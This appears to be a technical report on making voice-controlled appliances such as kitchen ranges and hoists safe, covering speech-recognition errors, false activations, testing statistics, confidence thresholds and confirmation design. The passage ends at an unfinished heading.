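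An average error rate may hide a group of people for whom the product barely works. In tests by Tay and colleagues, seven recognisers had word error rates of 2.2% to 6.8% on English with foreign accents, and lower rates on English speakers over 50. On English-speaking children, the rates were 18.2% to 29.4%. On Mandarin with regional accents, six of the seven got more than a third of the characters wrong, while the seventh, Qwen2-Audio, got 7.5% wrong. A manufacturer can't assume that a recogniser that handles accents in one language will handle them in another.

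Filling such gaps in a test with computer-generated voices can understate the error rate. When Tay and colleagues tested child speech, Whisper Large V3, an open recogniser from OpenAI, had an error rate of 3.7% on artificial children's voices and 21.7% on real ones. The artificial voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children.

People with impaired speech often also have limited movement, so they may have the most to gain from a kitchen range they can operate by voice. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, a group of disorders that weaken control of the muscles used in speaking. For mild dysarthria, the leading services had word error rates of about 1 to 2%, as low as for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service had an error rate above 51%. The mild group had only two speakers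 and the severe group had four. All the speakers wore a microphone on the head, so error rates would probably be higher for someone speaking from across a kitchen.

Training a recogniser on recordings of the person who will use it can substantially reduce these errors. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes such a recogniser, trained and run on the user's own hardware so that recordings that reveal a health condition stay at home. It also concludes that word error rate alone can't establish whether such a recogniser is useful to the person. The range's manufacturer would want that user's command error rate, and especially the share of missed "off" commands.

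### Words from silence and noise

Some recognisers produce text when nobody has spoken. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 301,317 clips without speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. About a third of the invented texts were "thank you" or "thanks for watching", probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles.

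The problem persists in a model that many products still use. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that the same version of Whisper wrote words for 61.9% of clips of plain room noise. Zolkepli attributes this to the part of Whisper that writes the text, which is a language model and continues with whatever text is likely when the sound gives it little evidence. Newer models may do better, though *MECAT* (2025) shows results for only two silent clips, too few to establish a rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Qwen3-Omni correctly reported no speech in them, while an older Qwen model invented the sentence "I'm going to go ahead and do that".

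With fixed intents, most text the recogniser invents is harmless because, like "thanks for watching", it matches no command. A language model that interprets every input as a possible command is riskier. In either design, the recogniser may also complete a cut-off sentence with words the speaker never said, and the range could then be set to a temperature nobody chose.

One remedy for invented text is a voice activity detector, a small program that passes on only the parts of a recording that seem to contain speech. Barański and colleagues tested such detectors on speech surrounded by other sounds. A good detector reduced the share of recordings with invented text from about 21% to 0.2%, while a weaker one left it at 12% or more.

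Another remedy is to train the recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking, but this can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had trained with silence and noise. It produced words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered 41.1% of phrases that someone really said, compared with 69.8% for the original. It also produced nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech, so it could miss an operator shouting "stop, stop, stop". Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both audio without speech and computer-generated speech containing the phrases it tends to produce by mistake. The best version produced words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of real phrases, so rejecting noise and recognising speech are compatible to some extent. But it still produced words for 47.8% of real-world recordings without voices.

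### False activation by television and conversation

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, played television programmes, news and other recordings to 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers and found hundreds of sounds that activated them by mistake. Manufacturers were already using second checks. An Amazon Echo sent the sound to a larger recogniser on Amazon's servers, which could cancel the activation within one or two seconds. That is fast enough for an oven, but if the hoist didn't wait for the answer, its load would move 13 to 27 centimetres in that time at the assumed lowering speed.

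The same sounds still cause errors in recent detectors. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes software for detecting whether speech is addressed to the device. The software's false-trigger rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8% with a television on. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) describes a further check that runs after speech recognition. In cases the existing system had got wrong, this check caught about 40% of the unintended activations.

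Percentages like these don't fit into the formula until someone converts them to hourly rates. *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (2025), a study of detecting words in brain recordings, gives a conversion that works for microphones too. It uses recall, the share of real commands that the detector accepts, and precision, the share of its activations that are real commands:

*false activations per hour = recall × commands per hour × (1 / precision − 1)*

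Using sound alone, the detector in *Selective Attention System (SAS)* has a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.89. At 30 commands an hour, it would miss about five commands and activate falsely about three times every hour, assuming the workshop has the same mix of commands and other speech as the test. With more chatter and fewer commands, precision would fall.

It is therefore better to measure the hourly rate directly, on long recordings of the sounds found where the product will be used. Lin and colleagues did this for their drone. Their basic detector gave about one false alarm an hour on rotor noise alone, 27 an hour with background sounds such as alarms, footsteps and traffic, and 143 an hour with people talking nearby. The last figure includes some real command words that nobody addressed to the drone. Adding background sounds and overlapping words to the training data roughly halved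 these rates. Lin and colleagues conclude that the drone needs a wake word, and the same evidence suggests that the hoist shouldn't respond to the word "down" on its own.

For the range, false activations could easily matter more than misheard commands. Developers sometimes compare wake-word detectors at a setting that allows 0.1 false alarms an hour, as *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* does. In a kitchen where the microphone is always on, that would be 876 a year. If one in 1,000 of these (an invented figure) switched on an element with something flammable on it, that would happen about once a year. By comparison, if someone gave six commands a day, 1% were misheard, and 1% of those errors were hazardous, a hazardous error would happen about once every four and a half years.

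### How much testing proves what

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if the true chance of failure is p per trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Test with no failures | 95% upper bound |
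|---|---|
| 300 commands | 1% of commands |
| 3,000 commands | 0.1% of commands |
| 3,000 hours | 1 failure in 1,000 hours |
| 3 million hours | 1 failure in a million hours |

The tests in the first two rows are practical. A manufacturer could record 300 examples of "stop" in each of several kinds of noise, and should test these separately from the other commands because errors on a rare word hardly affect the overall average. The last row gives the operating time needed to show performance level d by testing alone. One hoist running day and night would need about 342 years. A thousand hoists, each running two hours a day for 250 days a year, would need six years without a dangerous failure, and someone would have to notice and report any failure that occurred. After one failure, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

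The rule also shows how uncertain published results can be. One of the drone detectors gave no false alarms on rotor noise, but Lin and colleagues had only 4.4 hours of that noise, so the true rate could be as high as 0.7 an hour. The 2.4% that Zolkepli reports for room noise is one clip out of 42, so the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

Even these bounds are too optimistic if the trials aren't independent. Zolkepli's 42 clips consist of six background noises at seven lengths, so they contain much less information than recordings from 42 different rooms would. Similarly, suppose 20 operators each say 150 commands and the hoist makes no hazardous errors. If all 3,000 trials were independent, the bound would be 0.1%. But if a particular accent always causes the error and other accents never do, the test has only 20 independent trials, and up to about 14% of all operators could still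 have the problem. Replaying the same recordings to the same software adds no evidence. Manufacturers should therefore add people, rooms and machines to a test before adding repetitions.

Repeating a missed command also helps less when errors are correlated. If the hoist misses one "stop" in ten and the misses are independent, two attempts will both fail one time in a hundred. But a grinder that drowned out the first "stop" is probably still running during the second, so the true rate may be much closer to one in ten.

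The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the hoist executes 1% of commands wrongly in normal conditions and 30% while someone uses the grinder, which is 5% of the time. The overall rate is then 2.45%, and more than half of the errors occur while the grinder is in use. Brief changes in conditions can be easy to overlook. In the drone study, recognisers that continuously estimated the background noise lost 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy when the rotors changed speed just before a command. A hoist with similar software could have the same weakness just after its motor starts, when the operator may urgently need to say "stop". Ivry and colleagues recommend running each recording twice, once with the disturbance added and once without, so that any difference in the machine's actions comes from the disturbance.

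The software also has to stay the same. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten wordings of the same instruction to transcribe speech. The wording made almost no difference on English, but on recordings of Chinese children the error rate had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points across the ten wordings. Even editing the instructions can therefore invalidate earlier test results. A manufacturer that updates its recogniser every few months will never accumulate six years of evidence about any one version.

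## Deciding when to reject a command

Software between the language layer and the controller can reject a misheard command before it becomes a wrong action. It should first check that the command is valid, meaning that the device exists, has the requested function and can accept the requested value. This check needs only a list of devices and what they can do. If the command is valid, the software should then check whether the language layer's confidence in its interpretation is high enough. This is much harder because the confidence has to be reliable.

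### Checking that a command is valid

*TRAIL* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) gave three small language models a simulated home with two lights, a thermostat and a front-door lock. When asked to turn on a bedroom air conditioner that didn't exist, the largest model wrote a command for it, and the other two changed the living-room thermostat. When asked for 150% brightness on a scale of 0 to 100, the smallest model left the value at 150 in its command. When told "good night, secure the front door", two models wrote malformed commands that a lock would ignore, and the third unlocked the door before locking it. Any of these three responses could leave the door unlocked overnight.

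One remedy is to restrict what the model can write. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and picks each one according to probabilities. The surrounding software can set the probability to zero for every token that would break a grammar, a set of rules for the format of the output. The designer often writes these rules as a schema, which lists the fields of a command and the values each field may take. For the kitchen range, a schema could allow only the four existing surface elements and an oven temperature from 50 to 250 °C.

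The schema should also have a "none of these" option. Without it, the model has to choose an existing device when the user asks for one that doesn't exist.

It is safer to let the model write an out-of-range number and have ordinary code reject it than to block the number with a grammar. If a model that writes one digit at a time is about to set a light to 150%, a grammar with a limit of 100 will allow "15" and block the final zero, so the light goes to 15%. The code shouldn't substitute the nearest permitted value either. Someone who asks a Celsius oven for 350 probably means 350 °F, which is about 177 °C, but substitution would set an oven with a 250 °C maximum to 250 °C.

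### How well models reject impossible requests

For *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and used GPT-3.5 to write more than 170,000 requests. Many of these are for a device or function that the home lacks, and the model should respond to them with an error message. They gave 13 models a description of every device in the home and tested them with and without four worked examples. A model succeeds on a request only if it handles every part correctly.

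The table shows some of the success rates. The last column comes from *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which adds a two-stage rejection method to the small model in the column before it.

| Request | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, examples | o3-mini, examples | Qwen2.5-7B, examples | Qwen2.5-7B, two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valid command | 46.7% | 74.3% | 83.8% | 67.0% | 50.4% |
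| One invalid command | 79.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% | 14.1% | 87.0% |
| Several, all valid | 13.9% | 45.7% | 57.5% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| Several, all invalid | 0% | 61.9% | 64.0% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Several, mixed | 2.1% | 23.4% | 38.5% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| All requests | 48.1% | 66.9% | 74.4% | 30.0% | 58.6% |

GPT-4o's 0% overstates its weakness, because the model handled many of the individual parts correctly and the test had only 97 requests of this type. All these models are also old, and current ones probably do better. The small model's 14.1% is more worrying for appliance makers, since a small model is the kind that fits inside an appliance. About a third of GPT-4o's failures involved format errors, such as quotation marks around the name of a mode, which a grammar would easily prevent.

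In the two-stage method, the model first compares the request with a snapshot of the home and rejects it if the devices don't exist. If the request passes, the model writes the commands, and ordinary code checks that the room exists, that the device is in that room and that the device has the requested function. These checks don't cover values, so an invalid brightness of 150 would pass. Most of the improvement on invalid commands seems to come from the ordinary code. In a separate test on 1,000 tasks, the method rejected 83.3% of single invalid commands without its first stage and 88.7% with it.

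The method also lowered success on single valid commands, from 67.0% to 50.4%. Whether it is worth using depends on how often people give commands that can't be carried out. In HomeBench, about 39% of all requests are single invalid commands, which is surely far more than in a real home. If only 5 in 100 commands were invalid, the method would catch about 4 more of them and fail on about 16 more of the valid ones. That would be a bad trade for a lamp, but it could be a good one for a kitchen range if the extra failures are refusals and not wrong actions, which can't be determined from the success rates. The comparison is also only approximate, because Jin and colleagues describe a test of 2,500 instructions, while their figures for the unmodified model match those that Li and colleagues obtained on 17,366.

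Trail, a system built by Masood and colleagues, uses a model with about 4 billion parameters to answer three multiple-choice questions rather than write a command. The model picks a room, a device in that room, and an operation on that device. The options come from the home's current device list, plus "none". Ordinary code then reads any number directly from the request and rejects the number if it is out of range.

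On requests from familiar homes, Trail got 86.2% completely right, slightly less than the 89.7% for a model of the same size trained to write commands. Trail did better on about 2,000 requests for which the researchers had changed the home or its description, getting 85.3% right compared with the other model's 69.8%. When the device list lacked information that the request needed, Trail correctly refused 88.5% of the time and the other model 24.5%. These harder tests are more relevant to a manufacturer because customers add and rename devices after they buy the product. But in entirely new homes, Trail got only 68.5% right.

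### Valid commands that are still wrong

A command can pass every validity check without being what the speaker wanted. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an older smart-home system was asked to set the dehumidifier in the store room to 0. The store room had no dehumidifier, so the system turned down the one in the study instead. That command was valid because the study has a dehumidifier with that setting. Trail made a similar mistake when it was asked to make a room at 21 °C "a bit warmer" and set the thermostat to 26 °C.

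*LocalIntent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's output passes automatic checks without matching the reference answer. In this smart-building system, a model first classifies each request as immediate or as a lasting rule, such as turning on the lights whenever someone enters. It then writes a command, a rule, a question or a rejection, and ordinary code checks the devices, actions and values. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters each handled 155 requests. Of the 620 outputs, 511 passed the checks, but 277 of those (54%) differed from the reference answer in at least one respect.

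Some of the 277 were harmless, since the outputs included questions and rejections, and the reference answers didn't cover every acceptable response. But many must have been real errors. For requests other than lasting rules, the models got the action and its values right in only 42.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% when given a more generic two-step prompt. These scores may be too high, because some examples in the prompts resembled the test requests.

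Validity checks help even less with the hoist, because it has few commands and nearly all of them are valid nearly all the time. If the recogniser turns "lower half a metre" into "lower a metre", or "up" into "down", checking the command against the device list won't catch the error.

### Why stated confidence can mislead

To catch these errors, the system must estimate how likely each interpretation of a command is to be right. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often the interpretations are right, so that about 90% of the interpretations with a confidence of 90% are correct.

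The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models said they were 88% confident and were right 79% of the time. The gap was largest on hard questions. When guessing someone's age at death to within a year, the models gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was under 10%. On easy questions they were often underconfident. If this pattern carries over to voice commands, stated confidence will be least reliable for unclear commands, where it matters most.

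*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. The model generates the stated number as text, like the rest of its output, and it has learned how people express confidence, not how often its own answers are right. Small models seem especially bad at judging their own accuracy. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

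Larger models vary in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and stated 25% confidence each time would score about 0.19, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. The small, fast Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. A manufacturer therefore has to test the exact model it plans to ship.

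It is usually better to use the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, which separate right answers from wrong ones more reliably, and then correct them with test data. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The developer picks the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on examples the model hasn't seen. Scaling changes the confidence in the most likely option but not which option that is.

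Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) point out in *MICE for CATs* that calibration alone isn't enough for deciding which commands to reject. A system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate correct actions from wrong ones. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a function call was correct, partly from how the answer developed inside the model. In their high-risk test, a correct call earned 1 point, a wrong call lost 9, and not acting scored 0. Llama 3 8B averaged −0.32 points with its raw probabilities, which is worse than never acting. The best version of the classifier raised the average to only +0.02.

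For spoken commands, the confidence estimate has to cover every step from sound to command, because a plain transcript leaves out the speech recogniser's uncertainty. The developer should therefore calibrate the estimate on recordings rather than typed text.

### When to act without asking

Suppose a wrong action costs H, asking the user costs c, and the reading is right with probability p. If the machine acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average cost is (1 − p)H. If it asks, the cost is c. It should therefore act without asking only when

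*(1 − p)H < c*, or equivalently *p > 1 − c/H*.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold gives the lowest average cost if p is calibrated. They also show that a constant bias in p, in either direction, raises the cost.

Suppose a user needs 4 seconds to answer a question and 10 seconds to correct the mistake if the machine switches the wrong lamp. The machine should then act without asking whenever its confidence is above 1 − 4/10 = 60%, which covers most commands. If its confidence were ten percentage points too high, it would make only a few more mistakes.

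For a "down" command on the hoist, suppose, again for illustration, that a question costs €0.05 of the operator's time, that 5% of wrong actions are hazardous, and that a hazardous one costs €100,000 on average. H is then €5,000, and the threshold is 1 − 0.05/5,000 = 99.999%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the hoist reaches this level would take about 300,000 test commands without an error. In practice, the hoist would have to ask every time or use another safeguard that makes H much smaller.

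For "stop", however, asking for confirmation does more harm than acting on a misheard command (c is greater than H). A mistaken stop delays work by a few seconds, but the load keeps moving while the hoist asks "did you say stop?" The hoist should therefore stop however low its confidence is.

H also depends on the state of the machine, as with the hoist's magnet, so a product needs a threshold for each row of its hazard table. Trail uses one threshold for all commands. It multiplies the probabilities of the room, the device and the operation, and refuses if the result is below 0.27. If those probabilities are accurate, this threshold is right when a refusal does 73% as much harm as a wrong action. It may be reasonable for a light but is far too lenient for a door lock.

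Ordinary code should make the comparison with the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals, telling them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Some models usually acted on their own at an accuracy of about 55%, while others still usually asked a human above 90%, and models from the same family could differ widely. Telling a small Qwen model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking raised its share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised the share to 78.8%. Special training raised it to nearly 100%, but only by teaching the model a calculation that one line of code can do.

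The rule has two weaknesses. It assumes that asking the user always settles the matter, but the recogniser can mishear the answer too, especially if noise caused the doubt. It also minimises average loss, so it will allow an injury if that saves enough people enough seconds. A safety target such as performance level d limits dangerous failures regardless of how much time they save. The rule is good for deciding when to interrupt the user, but it can't show that the hoist is safe.

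### Trading errors for rejected commands

Raising the threshold prevents wrong actions, but it also rejects commands the system had understood correctly. The table continues the hoist example, with 30 commands an hour, 5% of wrong actions hazardous, and no false activations. The values in the first two columns are assumptions, and a manufacturer would have to measure the real ones.

| Commands rejected | Commands wrongly executed | Hazardous wrong actions per hour | Rejections per hour |
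|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.015 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.3% | 0.0045 | 0.9 |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.0015 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 0.03% | 0.00045 | 7.5 |

A threshold that cuts wrong execution to 0.1% leaves 30 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0015 hazardous wrong actions an hour, or about one every 667 hours. This is a tenfold improvement, and it requires operators to repeat two or three commands an hour, which most would probably accept. The rate is still 1,500 times the limit for performance level d. Reducing it further means rejecting many more commands, because the remaining errors are ones to which the system gave high confidence scores. At the threshold in the last row, the hoist rejects one command in four, and an operator who has to repeat that many may well find a way to lower the threshold.

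The table's figures also hold only if the threshold removes the same proportion of harmless and hazardous errors. If the recogniser gives high confidence scores when it confuses "up" with "down" but low scores when it makes harmless errors, hazardous errors will make up more than 5% of those that remain.

### Sets of possible readings

Conformal prediction uses data to choose the threshold. It returns a set of possible interpretations that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to commands. If the set has one interpretation, the system acts on it. If it has a few, the system asks the user to choose, and if it has more than about seven, the system asks the user to rephrase.

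Suppose the hoist's designer wants the set to contain the right command 99% of the time and has 999 recordings with known answers. The designer scores each recording as 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right command, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the 990th, since (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. If that score is 0.94, the set for any new command includes every reading with a probability of at least 6%. A command that gets 97% for "up" produces a set with one reading, and the hoist moves. A command that gets 90% for "up" and 8% for "stop" produces a set with both readings, and the hoist should stop, which is the safer of the two.

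The method works with any model, even a badly calibrated one, because a poor model produces larger sets. On a public dataset with 64 intents, den Hengst and colleagues aimed for 95% and achieved it. The system could act immediately on 82% of requests, and when it had to ask, the question offered 2.8 options on average. On real requests to a Dutch bank, it could act immediately on only 25%, even with a lower target of 90%. Better models can reduce the number of questions, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes training a robot's language model to produce smaller sets for this purpose.

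*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies the same idea to robots that plan with a language model. For example, a robot told to put a bowl in the microwave should ask which one if there are several in front of it, since the wrong bowl could start a fire.

The guarantee covers all commands together, including those for which the system asks a question, so commands carried out without a question can have a higher error rate. In the 64-intent test, 5% of the sets could lack the right reading. If all of these sets had a single reading, about 6% of the commands carried out without a question would be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over different commands, so a rare one like "stop" needs its own recordings and its own threshold. If recognition were the hoist's only safeguard, it would need an error rate of one in 1.5 million. Guaranteeing that rate requires at least about 1.5 million recordings,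 because with fewer the set has to include every command.

The method also assumes that future commands are exchangeable with the calibration recordings, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) points out that robots have to work in changing conditions, where this assumption can fail. If the designer recorded the hoist's commands while the grinder was off, the 99% guarantee doesn't apply once someone turns it on. Enlarging the sets can preserve the guarantee, according to *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), but only if the designer knows the most that the new conditions could differ from the old ones. In a workshop where anyone can bring in a louder tool, the designer would have to guess.

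## Resolving ambiguous commands and asking for confirmation

A command can be ambiguous even when the recogniser gets every word right, because people leave out whatever seems obvious to them. They usually leave out one of four things.

| What is unclear | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Which device | "Turn on the front burner" | Front left or front right |
| Which setting | "Heat the oven" | The default temperature, the last one used, or the one tonight's dish needs |
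| How wide | "Turn everything off" | The surface elements, the whole range, or every device in the house |
| Until when | "Keep it warm" | For an hour, until someone switches it off, or every evening |

Software can easily detect a missing device or setting because the command message has a field for each. Width and duration are easier to overlook, since the message looks complete without them. A mistake about width may have turned off the Z20's headlights, and a single request can become a lasting rule if the software gets the duration wrong. If a range interpreted "heat the oven when I get home" as a lasting rule, it would heat up whenever the user came home, even just to collect a bag.

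### Noticing that a command is ambiguous

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva et al., 2025) classifies ambiguous requests by the knowledge needed to resolve them. Its dataset has 1,000 pairs of instructions to a kitchen robot, each with a list of the objects in the kitchen. The two instructions in a pair differ in one detail, so one might ask for coffee in a ceramic mug and the other for coffee in a mug, in a kitchen with several mugs.

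- **Preference** (42% of pairs): only the user knows the answer, as with the mug. The robot should always ask.
- **Common sense** (42.5%): most people would know the answer, such as using the toaster to toast bread. The robot should rarely ask.
- **Safety** (15.5%): most people would know the answer, but a wrong choice is dangerous, such as heating food on a plate that isn't microwave-safe. An unnecessary question is less annoying here.

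Ivanova and colleagues tested four language models with several methods for deciding when to ask, including three based on conformal prediction. Most combinations either almost never asked or almost always did, whatever the type of ambiguity. The instructions came in pairs, one ambiguous and one clear, and a good method should be less certain about the ambiguous one. The best combination did so in 44% of pairs, and the best with GPT-4 in 20%. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text describes most of the scores as lower. When they reran one of the conformal methods on an older set of 300 simpler tasks, it asked for help on 80% of them, although only 170 were ambiguous.

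The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably do better. The scoring also doesn't suit a product that can start a fire. Under it, a robot should ask only about preferences, so one that checks which plate to use loses marks, even though the designer of a range would prefer checking to guessing.

Relying on the model to notice that a command is ambiguous is therefore risky. Ordinary code can often detect the ambiguity instead. For example, the range's device list contains two front burners, so code can find that "the front burner" matches both, even if the model is confident that the user meant one of them.

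### Commands that get shorter

People also shorten their requests as they get used to a partner who knows what they want. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *PEC-Home* with 1,780 dialogues in which a user's commands to a smart home become less specific in four steps. The table shows how often two of the ten models they tested carried out the right operation in households of three people with different preferences.

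| Level | What the command still specifies | GPT-4o, command only | GPT-4o with past dialogues | Qwen2.5-7B with past dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room, device, action and setting | 56.0% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| 2 | Device, action and setting | 5.1% | 92.7% | 89.8% |
| 3 | Device and a vague aim, such as comfort | 1.0% | 76.1% | 64.0% |
| 4 | Device only | 1.3% | 55.7% | 48.5% |

Past dialogues help a lot, even with complete commands, probably because they also serve as worked examples. But GPT-4o still gets almost half of the level 4 commands wrong. It does slightly worse, at 50.7%, when one person's preferences change with the conditions in the home. Training two of the smaller models on the dataset improved their handling of complete commands but hardly helped with the shortest ones. Shan and colleagues left out reasoning models, which might do better, because they respond too slowly.

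A nearly complete command can be harder to handle than a very short one. Shan and colleagues also tested Sasha, an assistant that searches its record of past dialogues only when its language model triggers a search. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model, Sasha got 43.3% of the very short level 4 commands right but only 23.3% of level 2 commands, which leave out only the room. For level 2 commands, it often failed to determine whether to search the record.

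These scores may miss errors about how broadly a command applies. Shan and colleagues found that models sometimes carried out the requested operation and then performed others, which their main accuracy measure counts as a success. A car asked to turn off only the reading light would pass even if it also turned off the headlights. Manufacturers' tests should count every extra action as an error.

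The test also gives no credit for asking a clarifying question. A model that answered every level 4 command with "What temperature would you like?" would score zero, even though this would often be the best response for an oven.

### When to ask

The act-or-ask rule from the previous section sets a confidence threshold for a single reading. With several readings, a procedure that starts from their possible harm is easier to check:

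1. Ordinary code lists every plausible reading that the machine can carry out. It never adds devices, rooms or times beyond what the speaker named.
2. The code looks up each reading in the hazard table for the machine's current state. If all of them are harmless, the software picks the likeliest one from context.
3. If any reading could cause harm, the machine asks a question that names the options.
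4. If no clear answer comes within a few seconds, the machine does nothing, or holds its safe state if doing nothing would be dangerous.
5. The code repeats the hazard check just before the machine acts on an answer.

If the list in step 1 is empty, the machine must either ask a question or refuse. Liu and colleagues' system asks when more information could turn the request into something it can do, and refuses otherwise. Its questions and refusals contain no command, so a later stage can't carry one out by accident. If the model's output doesn't specify whether a request is immediate or lasting, the system guesses from words such as "when". A simpler system they used for comparison asks instead, which is the better default for anything that heats or moves.

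Context can prevent many unnecessary questions in step 2. If only one lamp is on, for example, "turn off the lamp" needs no question. Jin and colleagues therefore give their model the current state of the home. On a smart-home benchmark, their method raised the share of tasks completed without an unnecessary question from 42.9% to 71.4%. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the improvement is at most 14 tasks.

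Context is much less useful when a wrong guess could cause harm. "Turn on the front burner" could mean the left or the right one, and the range can't detect whether a chopping board is lying on one of them. It has to ask "left or right?" every time, even if the user has chosen the left one on the last twenty evenings.

The ban in step 1 on widening a command applies when the software can't find what the speaker named. If someone asks for the reading light and the car has no device by that name, the software should ask or refuse, and never substitute "all lights". The ban doesn't apply to an unqualified "stop", which names no machine. If an operator who controls two moving hoists says "stop", the command can mean both, and that is also the safer interpretation.

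In step 4, the system must treat silence as a refusal. The air traffic system tested at Vienna instead accepted any value that the controller hadn't rejected within ten seconds. That may be reasonable for a label on a radar screen, but if speech from a television programme activates a range's voice control, there may be nobody in the kitchen to reject the command.

The second hazard check, in step 5, is necessary because conditions can change during the conversation. Someone may walk under the hoist's load between the question and the "yes".

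### "Turn everything off"

Suppose two surface elements and the oven are on, and someone says "turn everything off" to the range. This could mean the two elements, all the heating, or everything in the range that has a switch, including the oven light and the cooling fan. If the microphone belongs to a whole-house assistant, "everything" could also include the freezer.

The freezer is outside the scope because the user was talking to the range. The fan is also excluded because the manufacturer left out any voice command for it, and it keeps running until the oven has cooled. That leaves the heating and the light. Switching off the heating might spoil a roast the user wanted to keep cooking, but it won't hurt anyone, whereas leaving the oven on could be dangerous if the user is about to go out. The range should therefore switch off all the heating and the light immediately, without asking,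 and then announce what it has done. A user who only meant the surface elements can turn the oven back on.

It is harder to decide how long the command applies. Suppose the user had also programmed the oven to start at six o'clock. "Everything" may or may not include that timer. At worst, wrongly keeping the timer would heat the oven in an empty house, while wrongly cancelling it would make dinner late. Because the first mistake is hazardous, the range asks, "The oven is set to start at six. Should I cancel that?"

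The user may already have left. If the range does nothing, the timer will keep running and start the oven. The range should instead enter its safe state by cancelling the timer and displaying a message about it.

Unlike "Turn everything off", the command "Turn everything on" calls for a question before the system acts, because every reading of it heats something that may have a tea towel on it. But few cooks need to switch on the oven and all four elements together, so the manufacturer could leave the command out.

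### What each form of confirmation catches

Confirmation can also catch errors in commands that seem clear. Different forms of confirmation catch different errors, as the table shows for "oven to 200".

| Form | Range heard 250 | Television gave the command | Visitor gave the command | Plastic tray in the oven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the command and starts | Only if the user objects | Only if someone hears it | No | No |
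| Asks "are you sure?" | No | Usually | No | No |
| Asks "heat the oven to 250?" | Yes, if the user listens | Usually | No | No |
| Asks for a spoken PIN | No | Yes | Yes, unless the visitor has overheard it | No |
| Shows the command on a phone for a tap | Yes, if the user reads it | Yes | Yes, if the phone is locked | No |
| Waits for a button press on the oven | Only if the user reads the display | Yes | No | Perhaps, if the user looks inside |

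A confirmation question needs to repeat the details that matter, including any that the software filled in. "Are you sure?" is a poor question because it doesn't show users what the range recognized. Users who said 200 will answer yes even if the range recognized a different number.

A PIN helps stop intruders and children by checking that the speaker is allowed to give a command, but it does little about misrecognition. If a lock system mishears "unlock the back door" as "unlock the front door", the owner will give the correct PIN and the front door will open. A spoken PIN also becomes less secure each time someone says it in front of other people.

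A yes/no question keeps most false activations from leading to an action, because usually nobody replies. But the source of the false activation may still be playing, and television speech includes "yes" quite often. The recogniser can also misrecognise the reply. In the workshop noise study, the better recogniser often recognised "no" as "go", an error that could make a hoist move after the operator had refused. Confirming with a tap or a button press avoids both problems.

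Only confirmation by a button on the oven requires someone to go to it, and that person still has to look inside. Manufacturers can also require the user to enable remote operation at the appliance before giving a command.

### Confirmation on current home platforms

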